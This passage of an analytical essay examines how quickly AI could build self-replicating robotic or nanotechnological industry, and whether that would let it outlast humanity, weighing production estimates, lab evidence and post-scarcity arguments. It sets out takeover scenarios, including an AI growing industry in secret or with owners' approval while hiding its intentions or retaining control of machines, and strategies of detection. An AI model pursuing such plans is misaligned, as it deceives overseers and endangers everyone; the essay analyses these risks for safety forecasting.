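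Different production methods could speed up growth without new technology. Binder points out that companies chose today's methods when labour was expensive, so they bought elaborate machines to save on workers. If robot labour were almost free, it could make sense to build steel mills more like those of 1947, which needed many workers but less equipment. Factories could also do without offices, and machines would not have to last for decades, because in an economy that doubled every year, output would grow a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life. Changes like these bring Binder's central estimate down to between four and eight months, though he is much more confident about removing offices than about making equipment less durable.

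### Why growth would start slowly

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries and enough robots to run them. Today's economy has neither, since it produces many consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools needed to build robots. Binder therefore expects overall production to take several years to double after AI can do all human work.

The main reason is easiest to see in a simple model from *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Investors put a share *s* of the economy's yearly output *Y* into a separate automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. If that sector can grow at a rate *g*, its capital after *t* years is

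(*s Y* / *g*) × (e^(*g t*) − 1).

Total output doubles when the automated sector produces as much as the rest of the economy. About 13 percent of US output goes into physical capital such as buildings and equipment. If investors redirected all of it to the automated sector, Binder finds that output would double in about five years. If they redirected only 0.1 percent, it would still double in about twelve years, because compound growth makes up for much of the smaller initial investment.

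A more detailed version tracks 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production can double within months because they start small. Electricity takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. If people saved only 30 percent of output and new capital took a year to start working, the first doubling of energy would take longer, but still less than seven years. Converting existing buildings would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing.

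*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simpler example with a similar pace of growth. If automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and owners devote three-quarters of them to making more factories, the number of factories grows by 75 percent every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

### How many robots factories could make

Binder's tables group machinery into a few broad industries, so they could hide a shortage of one small part. Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI looked for such shortages in April 2026. They asked how fast production could grow if a sudden improvement in AI made robots useful for most manual work, with people still running the factories.

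Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, so the trend is weak evidence of future demand from factories. Production of four-legged robots, which have practical uses in inspection and security, reached about 81,000 and was doubling every ten months.

The scarcest components are precision reducers, sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The basic humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else buys any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far more plentiful.

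The gears are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière expect production to expand. New factories would take longer to add supply at first. A manufacturer in China could build one in six to nine months if money were not a constraint, while most Western countries would need two years or more. Western companies could instead convert car plants in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and up to 120,000 to operate them.

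Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for robots suddenly soars at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 would go into building factories. They consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Past emergencies give some evidence that industry can expand rapidly. In the Second World War, annual growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. American manufacturers also built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, but it took four years despite enormous government spending. Demand for a robot that could replace most manual workers might be even greater than wartime demand, though a wartime government can also order car makers to build tanks.

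### How long it would take to make 30 million robots

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI population. Suppose the number is 30 million and a humanoid robot works as well as a person. AI would then need 30 million robots if each replaced one worker, or 10 million if each could cover three shifts. For comparison, US manufacturing employed the equivalent of 12.5 million full-time workers in 2022, according to FRED's *Full-time equivalent employees*.

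The table shows how long factories would take to make that many robots, counting from the end of 2030 and excluding robots made earlier. Production stays at its 2030 rate *P* in the "steady" columns and doubles every year in the "doubling" columns, so in the doubling case factories have made *P* × (2^*t* − 1) / ln 2 robots after *t* years.

| Robots a year at the end of 2030 | 10 million, steady | 10 million, doubling | 30 million, steady | 30 million, doubling |
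|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 6.7 years | 2.5 years | 20 years | 3.9 years |
| 3 million | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 10 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 million | 1.0 year | 0.8 years | 3.0 years | 1.6 years |

If robot production kept doubling every year, AI would have enough robots between late 2031 and late 2034, about four to seven years after demand took off. That rate is an assumption, but not an extreme one, since Denain and Rivière estimate that a large demand shock could make output of even long-established kinds of robot double every 10 to 16 months. Their estimate excludes robots that help build other robots, which would speed up production further once there were enough of them.

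Production at a constant rate might never supply enough robots. If robots lasted five years, factories making 3 million a year could sustain at most 15 million. Durability therefore matters as much as the production rate. The robots would also need the right skills and would have to be in the right places, since 30 million machines in warehouses could not run a chip factory.

Binder's forecast is towards the faster end of this range. *The AI Industrial Explosion* forecasts that, with factories running around the clock, there would be more than 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder notes that this is broadly comparable with Epoch AI's figures, but it is closest to the higher ones. If production rose steadily from 200,000 robots a year to 10 million over three years, then doubled in the fourth, about 22 million would be built in total over the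 four years. If production reached only 3 million a year by the third year before doubling, the total would be about 7 million.

### Objections to an industrial explosion

Some work may be hard to automate. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines take over most tasks, but people still do the rest, and more output from one task cannot easily make up for too little from another. Automation makes output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would have been if growth had not accelerated. Their paper is very preliminary, and its estimate of how quickly automation spreads came from ChatGPT.

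Binder replies that workers replaced by machines can do the remaining tasks. If people still have to do one task in 20, all the workers can move to that task, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. He expects AI to have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by then. This works only if people can switch jobs easily, which is doubtful if the last tasks require years of training at a particular chip factory. It also requires a human workforce, so it wouldn't help an AI trying to outlast humanity.

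The disagreement is partly about how complete automation will be. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed economists' models of advanced AI, found that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even if machines did no research. Automating research alone might not. Most economists' forecasts of modest growth are therefore compatible with Binder's calculation if those economists expect people to still be needed.

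Chips might be a particular bottleneck. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that even huge spending could double such a complicated industry every year. Binder answered that chips account for a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long delays by starting more factories. But he had not studied chips in detail, and they could still be hard to replace even if they account for little of the cost.

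Companies might also adopt the technology slowly. Binder thinks this would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, and calls a few years of delay a rounding error when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for a long-range forecast of output, but the delay matters more for safety, because during those years an AI would still depend on human workers, and people could still refuse to hand over more of their work.

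Regulation could slow growth for longer. Binder doubts that governments could prevent it forever, because any country that allowed the robots would soon have a much larger industrial base than its rivals. A two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. He discusses this competitive pressure in a July 2026 podcast, Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* But a country that allowed the robots would also need advanced chips and the machines that make them, and a few countries control most of that supply.

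Binder finds that even large increases in mining costs would do little to slow the whole economy, because mining makes up only about 1 percent of output. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out after output had grown severalfold. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran on solar or nuclear power would double about every year and a half at projected 2030 costs, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. With current solar technology, the power industry would take 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment, far longer than any other industry Binder examined.

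Another commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* wondered who would buy all these goods while people remained in control. Others replied that rival countries could always want more weapons, and that an AI building factories for its own purposes would not need customers. Limited consumer demand might therefore slow a peaceful boom, but not an arms race or growth directed by an AI that had taken control.

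None of these replies establishes that an industrial explosion will happen. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder's analysis starts from AI that can do all human work. Cotra and Lee, in their dispute about hands, repairs and tacit knowledge, disagree about whether such AI will arrive soon.

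### Building it unnoticed

An AI trying to build this industry in secret would have trouble hiding its size. Making 10 million robots within ten years would mean averaging a million a year, which would take about two factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and twice the world's present output of the scarcest gears. Each robot uses about 1 kilowatt, so 10 million would need 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The chips that controlled them would need more power.

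A smaller project would be easier to hide but would be further behind open industry. In the simple growth model, the size of the automated sector is proportional to the share of output invested in it. If an AI diverted 0.1 percent of US output while investors openly put in 13 percent, the secret industry would always be 130 times smaller than the open one. Even 0.1 percent is about $30 billion a year, and an AI would have to spend much of it on machine tools and power equipment that other buyers were competing for.

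Such a project could still become large enough to be dangerous. If it grew at 0.6 a year from the start and needed three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, after about five years its output would equal 1 percent of the US economy's. But a small operation probably could not grow that fast, because it would need mines, chip factories and power plants before it could reproduce. Until then, it would have to buy parts from suppliers, who could notice what it was buying or stop selling to it.

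Secrecy might not be necessary, however. Binder expects investors to invest heavily in automated factories as soon as AI can run them, and to bid up the price of machinery and construction. During that boom, an AI could help design and manage an enormous industry with the owners' approval. It would have to hide only its intentions, or some way of keeping control of the machines when the owners wanted to take it back. Inspectors who counted factories and measured electricity use would find nothing wrong, so they would also have to test whether people could still shut down the robots, replace their software and operate the power stations without the AI.

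## Whether new technology could replace a large industrial base

An AI would not need millions of robots or a chain of chip factories if it could invent something much smaller to do the same work. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI with some way of affecting the world, such as an internet connection, would have little trouble gaining overwhelming power that did not depend on human infrastructure. His usual example of how it could do this is nanotechnology, or molecule-scale machines. He treats this as a lower bound on what the AI could do, since it might find something better that nobody has thought of.

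Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularized the idea of building machines with atomic precision, according to Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026). Drexler imagined a programmable "nanofactory", which GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes as a machine the size of a desktop or larger. Tiny devices inside it would follow a data file, as a 3D printer does, and guide each reactive molecule into place, whereas molecules in ordinary chemistry collide at random. The raw materials would be common elements such as carbon and silicon.

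A nanofactory could build another nanofactory, so a single working machine could lead to a great many. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that tiny factories based on Drexler's ideas could double in number every hour. If the first weighed a trillionth of a gram, 60 doublings would produce more than a ton of them in two and a half days, as long as energy and materials lasted. Binder estimates that a fully automated version of today's industry would take about a year to double. Davidson and Hadshar place nanotechnology at the end of an industrial explosion, but the AI Yudkowsky describes would skip the earlier stages.

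The argument has four premises:

1. Small machines that copy themselves and build other useful things are physically possible.
2. An AI could design them with few experiments.
3. Equipment that already exists could make the first ones.
4. The AI could finish before anyone stopped it.

Someone who gave each premise a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 6 percent chance. At 90 percent each, it would be 66 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations of how intelligent the AI will be, because a more capable AI would make all of the last three premises more likely.

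### What biology proves

Compact machinery can copy itself without mines or factories, because living cells already do. Some algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight, and can double their numbers in less than a day. Like all cells, they contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to genetic instructions.

But algae cannot run AI software or make chips, as a substitute for industry would have to. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could go far beyond biology because evolution works through accidental changes, nearly all of which have to be useful on their own. Living things are also built mostly from proteins, which hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Engineers have already outdone evolution in some ways, for example by building aircraft that carry loads 10,000 times heavier than any bird can.

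One example from Yudkowsky and Soares is an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, designed in 1998. It would store oxygen under high pressure in a shell of diamond or sapphire-like material and deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Nobody knows how to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work, but they argue that only one design has to succeed, even if a thousand fail.

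*Grey goo is unlikely* argues against several ways in which tiny self-copying machines might be better than living cells. For example, they could not melt material as most 3D printers do, because large temperature differences do not last at such a small scale. Machines made of rare materials would have trouble finding more outdoors, where even algae and bacteria often run short of iron. These objections rule out some designs, but not all. Biology makes tiny self-copying machines plausible, but it has not combined the toughness of diamond, the growth rate of algae and the ability to build computers in one organism.

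### How far the laboratory work has got

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, traces what happened when researchers tried to build Drexler's machines. The Nanofactory Collaboration, whose main members were Freitas and Ralph Merkle, began in the early 2000s. It planned to learn to place atoms mechanically, then assemble complex structures, then run many assembly operations at once. It expected to finish these steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

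Almost everyone in the collaboration worked on theory. The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months trying to work with diamond and got a few blurred images. One problem was repairing the microscope's tip. Researchers working on silicon can often restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. The theorists had calculated which tool would best place carbon on diamond, but the team could not see the surface well enough to use one.

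titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the 2023 rate of research, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts had been much too optimistic before. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

Part of this account is now out of date. In May 2026, researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, including Freitas and Merkle, reported that they could use mechanical force to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They used single molecules as tools, each carrying one pair, and the pair ended up in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent). They arranged nine pairs in an X and, in other experiments, added a second pair to the first to make a chain of four atoms.

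A 93 percent success rate is impressive for moving atoms, but building machines would require a much higher one. At that rate, the chance of placing nine pairs in a row without a mistake is 0.93⁹, or 52 percent. One of the gears that Drexler's work inspired has about 3,500 atoms. If building it took 1,750 steps, an even chance of a perfect gear would require each step to succeed about 99.96 percent of the time.

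Correcting mistakes would make this easier, and better tools can improve reliability quickly. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reported that on a surface without special preparation, the team got the result it wanted only 40 to 60 percent of the time and could plan about five steps at most. The team then redesigned the tool for removing silicon atoms, mainly by replacing one of its germanium atoms with carbon, and the new tool worked in all 163 attempts. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. The team also removed some stray atoms left by earlier steps, which it called a preliminary form of error correction.

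These experiments are still near the start of Drexler's programme. The X contains 18 carbon atoms, while a ribosome has more than 100,000 atoms. Cowie and colleagues worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero, with a laboratory microscope that cannot make any of its own parts. Still, less than three years after titotal described placing a single pair of carbon atoms as too hard, researchers were doing it routinely on silicon. His guess of 60 years assumed a constant rate of research, which could change a great deal if AI did the work.

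### Whether intelligence can replace experiment

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought carefully about how good AI might become but not about how hard particular technologies would be to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, such as a self-replicating space probe, and specifying how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they can use. Nanotechnology would suit this exercise, because people who agree about the AI can still disagree about whether it would need months or decades to develop the technology.

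Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their supplement, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, making the whole trip only two and a half times as fast.

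They also expect a highly intelligent AI to reduce the time that experiments take. It could find answers in old data, run many quick tests at once, or build a device that would work whichever of several theories was true. Designers of space probes already do something like this, because they cannot launch a new probe every time they have an idea. The Human Genome Project did most of its mapping in its last two years, after researchers had improved their methods, and finished two years early. Einstein worked out general relativity from existing observations, and it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before the 1919 eclipse provided a new test.

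These examples show that good thinking can save a lot of experimental work, but they are not equally relevant. Einstein was looking for one general law, whereas someone building a nanofactory has to get thousands of details right. Moriarty's trouble with the tip came from a practical detail that the theorists' calculations left out. The genome project took 13 years even with improved methods. Space engineers can often succeed on the first launch partly because earlier engineers tested similar parts.

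An AI might replace some experiments with simulations. titotal objects that the equations of quantum physics are too hard to solve exactly, and that the usual approximations need a great deal of computing power for large systems. With some common methods, the computing power needed rises with the cube of the number of electrons, and with some of the more accurate ones it rises with the seventh power. Ten thousand times as much computing power would let researchers simulate a system about 22 times as large with those common methods, but less than 4 times as large with the more accurate ones. Better algorithms could improve on this, though nobody knows by how much.

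Protein folding is the best precedent for getting around such limits. Critics once told Yudkowsky that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict the shapes proteins fold into. He says he hears this less often since the AI system AlphaFold 2 learned to do it. As a commenter on titotal's post pointed out, the problem is extremely hard in general, but good approximations are often enough for the proteins that matter.

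But AI learned to predict protein shapes from decades of laborious experiments, as Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) explains. AlphaFold 2 therefore replaced later experiments partly by learning from earlier ones. Researchers may need to collect much more data before AI can predict how proteins move or interact with drugs. No comparable body of experimental data exists for nanofactories, and a designer would need to know how the parts move and interact as well as their shapes.

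AI's rapid progress in mathematics during 2026 does not settle the matter either. A computer can check a proof, so a failed attempt uses only computing time, and an AI can learn from an enormous number of failures. Yudkowsky himself points out in *AGI Ruin* that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, so an AI would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere to a very different problem. Its skill at mathematics does not show how well it can do this, and Kapoor and colleagues found in 2026 that AI was still much weaker at open-ended research than at tasks with checkable answers.

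AI has contributed less in the laboratory. Blue and colleagues mention using machine learning to classify microscope images, and titotal expects AI to help prepare tips and position atoms. This could make experiments much faster, but somebody still has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. Robots might eventually do this too, but people would first have to build the robotic laboratory, and an AI could not use nanotechnology to build it.

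Current evidence supports a weaker version of the second premise, in which AI would greatly reduce the number of experiments but still need many of them. Yudkowsky and Soares's "best guess" is that developing nanotechnology is mostly a matter of thinking, with a fairly short period of testing. That may be true for an AI far more intelligent than any person, but AI's laboratory work so far doesn't come close to testing it.

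### Existing equipment and the time available

Some of the equipment for the first steps already exists, and CBN has used it to move atoms. Nobody has the series of intermediate tools that would lead from this equipment to a factory that could copy itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think biology could provide a shortcut, because cells already use proteins to make materials much stronger than protein, such as bone. titotal doubts that this would solve the chemical problems. A computer-controlled microscope can already position a tool very precisely, and a soft biological machine would not obviously do better.

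Running more experiments would also make a secret project more likely to be discovered. If each experiment carried an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the project, it would have about a 90 percent chance of staying secret through 10 experiments but only about a 5 percent chance through 300. titotal thinks people would probably detect and stop an AI that tried to build nanomachines, if they looked.

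But an AI might not have to work in secret. *AGI Ruin* also considers an AI that people have explicitly authorized to build nanotechnology. Companies already pay for research on atomically precise manufacturing and would presumably welcome an AI that was good at it. A company using one might see steady progress until the AI built a machine that could copy itself, and then have very little time to react. Exactly how much time would depend on how long that machine took to work reliably outside the laboratory.

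An AI could still take control if nanotechnology turns out to be impossible or slow. Yudkowsky and Soares say their guess about nanotechnology is not critical to their argument, and the takeover scenario in their book does not assume that AI can build with atomic precision. One commenter on titotal's post thought nanotechnology was essential to a narrower scenario, in which an AI needs no global supply chains and everyone dies without warning. This seems right, because without a compact substitute for industry, an AI that wanted to outlast humanity would have to acquire ordinary machines, which takes longer and is easier to see.

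### Restarting industry from a small stock

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that an AI might need very few ordinary machines. He imagines that everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann running on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots build more robots from salvaged parts and collect more chips and solar panels from nearby houses. Each working chip and panel can run another copy of the AI. Byrnes expects the growing population of AIs to learn to make chips eventually, because no people would be left to put them under time pressure.

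One critic replied that such equipment depends on long supply chains. The critic expected electricity grids to fail within days or weeks, trade to stop, and robots to break down with no factories to supply parts. The critic thought an AI would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, partly because it would have so little computing power and people have already used up the most accessible resources. But Byrnes had assumed that the solar panels were not connected to the grid. Once this was clear, the critic agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

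The amount of equipment needed at the start depends heavily on how efficient the AI is. A chip that drew 700 watts day and night would need batteries and about nine 400-watt solar panels, if the panels averaged a fifth of their maximum output. Karnofsky's figures imply that one leading chip can run about two copies of a human-level AI. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, one copy would take nearly 50 chips and more than 400 panels. An AI could find that many in a town with a data centre, but two robots would take a long time to connect them.

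Whether a robot population survives depends more on whether the robots can replace themselves than on how many there are at first. Suppose each robot builds two others, on average, before it breaks beyond repair, and that building and breakdowns happen randomly at steady rates. A population that starts with *n* robots then has a (1/2)*ⁿ* chance of dying out. With two robots the chance is 25 percent, and with 20 it is about one in a million. If each robot builds fewer than one other on average, the population will eventually die out, however large it starts.

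The calculation assumes that robots fail independently, but a shortage of one type of motor could stop all of them. Salvaged equipment would also wear out. Byrnes expects solar panels to work for about 30 years and well-kept chips to last for decades, so if restarting chip production took 300 years, the AI would run out of working chips long before then. It would probably have to make at least crude replacements within several decades.

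Byrnes thinks this is realistic because the chip industry has evolved to make chips cheaply, not to keep its supply chain simple. Machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons are much easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines, but they are far too slow for a commercial factory. An AI with plenty of time could use huge buildings full of them. It would still need pure silicon, chemicals and a lot of practical knowledge, so this answers only part of Lee's objection about tacit knowledge.

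If Byrnes is right, an AI could become self-sufficient almost as soon as it could do skilled repair work with clumsy robots. Lee's doubts about robots' hands would then matter more than how many factories people had automated. Byrnes's example also assumes that nobody is left to interfere. If even a few thousand people survived and understood what was happening, they could smash the panels of a small group of robots, so the AI would be safer with many such groups in different places.

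### Turchin's case for robots without nanotechnology

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the futurist Alexey Turchin lists the advantages nanotechnology would give an AI. The AI could prepare unseen, strike everywhere at once, operate without people, build its infrastructure within weeks and gain much better computers. Ordinary robots would take longer to build, and people could see and attack them before they were ready. Until then, the AI would depend on a few data centres and an electricity supply. Rival AIs would also have time to catch up.

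Turchin describes a scenario that requires neither superintelligence nor nanotechnology. Many people think each is unlikely, and therefore consider a scenario that requires both very unlikely. In Turchin's scenario, an AI gains control of a single country through human politicians, directs the construction of robots that build more robots, and attacks the rest of humanity only when it no longer needs anyone. Turchin considers independence from people the essential condition, and nanotechnology only the best way to achieve it.

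Turchin suggests that building this infrastructure might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and that it would have to grow to roughly the size of the whole world economy. A year looks much too short given the estimates of industrial growth. Binder expects production to take several years to double even after AI can do all human work, and a country with a quarter of world output would need two doublings to match the world economy's present size.

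Turchin accepts that an expansion on this scale would be hard to hide. Other governments would therefore have years to notice it, though they might spend that time copying it instead of trying to stop it.

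## Post-scarcity as a threshold

Turchin thought that an AI would need robotic industry about as large as the world economy before it could do without people. Industry on that scale could also feed and house a great many people, which suggests post-scarcity as another threshold. Post-scarcity is a state in which machines produce goods so cheaply and plentifully that the world could end material want for everyone. If an AI could not cause extinction before then, people would see abundance before they faced that danger.

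Hardly anyone seems to have explicitly proposed that AI would need to bring about post-scarcity before it could cause a catastrophe. Cotra comes closest in Planned Obsolescence, claiming that AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, but does not mention abundance. Most writers use "post-scarcity" for something AI might bring if all goes well. However, it is easy to build an argument for the threshold from claims that people do make, and the argument's flaws are not obvious.

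### Capacity, cheapness and access

The idea of post-scarcity is older than computers. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a century. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people satisfy only by being better off than others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, but that people would soon satisfy their absolute needs, and that three hours of work a day would then be enough for most people. Living standards in rich countries have risen roughly as much as he predicted, but full-time workers still work far more than three hours a day.

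Later writers emphasized machines more. Murray Bookchin's 1971 collection *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* argued that post-industrial societies could develop into post-scarcity ones, and nanotechnology enthusiasts expected Drexler's nanofactories to bring about post-scarcity. More recently, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the price of many goods will eventually fall dramatically" because of AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) criticizes such promises for making AGI seem unavoidable and resistance to it futile.

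"Post-scarcity" can mean that machines are able to produce plenty of goods, that those goods are cheap, or that everyone has them. These conditions could arise many years apart.

Whether the world can produce enough for everyone depends on the standard of living in question. World output is about $120 trillion a year, or nearly $15,000 per person. The blog post *Post scarcity is bullshit* argues that this is already enough to give everyone a decent standard of living, yet people still die when $5,000 would have saved them. Commenters disputed how much this proves. One asked whether any realistic policy could have shared out the existing wealth. Another pointed out that saving a life used to be much cheaper, perhaps $300 in today's money during the Russian famine of 1921–23, and that people have already taken the cheapest opportunities. But if the post is right about capacity, the world reached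 post-scarcity by a modest standard before AI could threaten anyone, so only a higher standard could help predict when AI will become dangerous.

Being able to produce more does not automatically make goods cheap. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors bid up machinery and construction. Owners can also charge for things that cost almost nothing to copy, as film studios and software companies do. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that AI will make analysis, design and other mental work much cheaper, but that land, energy, physical resources and human time will remain limited.

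Access also depends on what people own. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) uses a theoretical model to show that low production costs alone are not enough for abundance, because people may spend what they save on things that are still scarce. Suppose every household has $40,000 a year and spends half on manufactured goods and half on housing. If machines cut the price of the goods by 90 percent, the same goods cost $2,000, leaving $38,000 for housing. If nobody builds more homes, households bid against one another until rents approach $38,000, and landlords receive nearly all the gain. An unemployed household living on a $20,000 grant could easily buy the goods but would lose its home. If households instead used the money they saved to buy ten times as many goods, rents would not rise, so the outcome depends on what people want more of.

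Some things might stay scarce however much machines produced. *Post scarcity is bullshit* lists physical space, status, security, energy, and health and longevity. Status is scarce by definition, because one person can rank high only if someone else ranks lower. Health is a more doubtful entry. A commenter argued that once technology could keep a person well, their health would need only steady upkeep, whereas people can always find uses for more land. Realistically, then, post-scarcity means plenty of most goods rather than all of them.

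### The argument that plenty must come first

The best case for the threshold starts from what an AI would need in order to outlast humanity:

1. An AI that means to outlast humanity needs machines that can run and replace themselves without human labour.
2. Such machines can also build more of themselves, so a shortage of workers no longer limits production.
3. Without that limit, production could grow until there was plenty for everyone.
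4. So the world must reach post-scarcity before such an AI can kill everyone.

The first three claims are reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Post-scarcity would take years of economic growth, while the AI needs only enough machines to survive.

If the first self-sustaining industry produced 1 percent as much as the US economy, it would make about $300 billion worth of goods a year, or about $37 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. It would have to double about twelve times to reach ten times present world output by its own growth. An AI could outlive humanity with the industry at its original size, provided the industry included every process the AI needed, however small.

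The fastest-growing economy in Binder's calculations makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, not consumer goods and services, so its output would also be of little use to most people. The same machines could build homes, but only if somebody decided to use them that way. An AI that was preparing to do without people would have no reason to use steel for refrigerators instead of robots, except perhaps to keep people content while it still needed them.

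Neither post-scarcity nor self-sufficiency requires the other, and post-scarcity could come first, which is the opposite of the order an AI would prefer. Binder estimates that production could grow 20-fold while people still did one task in every 20. That could be enough for post-scarcity by a very generous standard, but AI would still stop running if everyone died.

A cautious AI might wait until it had overwhelming industrial superiority, by which time the capacity for plenty would exist, but it would not need to wait. An AI that had already gained control through governments, for example, would have no armies left to outproduce. A weaker version of the argument does hold up. An AI able to outlast humanity would have machines that could eventually have produced plenty, if people had controlled them and had enough time. This is little comfort, since people might never receive any of it.

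### Plenty and doom as alternative outcomes

Economists usually treat abundance as the alternative to catastrophe rather than a stage before it. Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, calls transformative AI a filter, beyond which civilization will either greatly accelerate its growth or vanish. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, turn this into a tree with four branching points: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are aligned with human flourishing, and, if so, whether it can correct those goals when circumstances change.

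With probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄ for these events, the chance of what they call "cornucopia" is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × (1 − *p*₄),

and the chance of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄.

Growiec and Prettner give several sets of illustrative probabilities. The table works out all four outcomes for three of them.

| *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄ | No transformative AI | AI without takeover | Cornucopia | Doom |
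|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The chance of doom hardly changes from row to row, while the chance of cornucopia rises tenfold. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show that two people could agree about the danger and still disagree widely about how likely cornucopia is.

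In this tree, AI takeover must come before a growth explosion, which reverses the order in the proposed threshold. Growiec and Prettner argue that without a takeover, slow human decisions would hold up everything else. Their definition of takeover includes people voluntarily handing over decisions to stay competitive. Without a takeover, they assume growth continues at 1.75 percent a year, which would take more than 130 years to raise output tenfold. After a takeover, they expect growth to approach 20 to 30 percent a year, the rate at which computing power has historically accumulated. At that rate, output would rise tenfold in about 9 to 13 years.

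The claim that rapid growth requires takeover seems too strong. Requiring a manager to approve every purchase would slow production, but other human decisions need not. If a legislature met once a year to decide how much output should go to consumers, and left the details to machines, the number of factories could still double every year. People would have to understand their options well enough for the vote to be meaningful, which may be the main difficulty. Still, the tree allows for humans to lose control before abundance arrives.

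What happens after a takeover depends on the AI's goals. In the simplest failure scenario that Growiec and Prettner describe, the AI maximizes production of something people do not need, traditionally paperclips, and leaves no resources to keep people alive. Output could then pass ten times its present level with nobody left to consume it, so production statistics alone could not distinguish this outcome from abundance.

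In some other failure scenarios, abundance comes first and helps cause the disaster. An AI with roughly the right goals might make people rich for decades while pollution or other side effects of growth built up, and then resist any correction. In another scenario, people come to depend on automated factories that they can't understand or repair, and then the AI stops working. Survivors would have to rebuild with their own labour and whatever technology they could recover. This last catastrophe requires people to depend on the machines. That condition resembles post-scarcity, but people could be poor and still meet it.

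A post by AI Impacts argues that unemployment and extinction caused by AI are basically the same issue and would probably happen together. In both cases, more capable agents with different goals leave people less able to obtain resources and influence. If so, people could lose their claim on what machines produce just as the machines became able to produce a great deal.

### When each threshold might arrive

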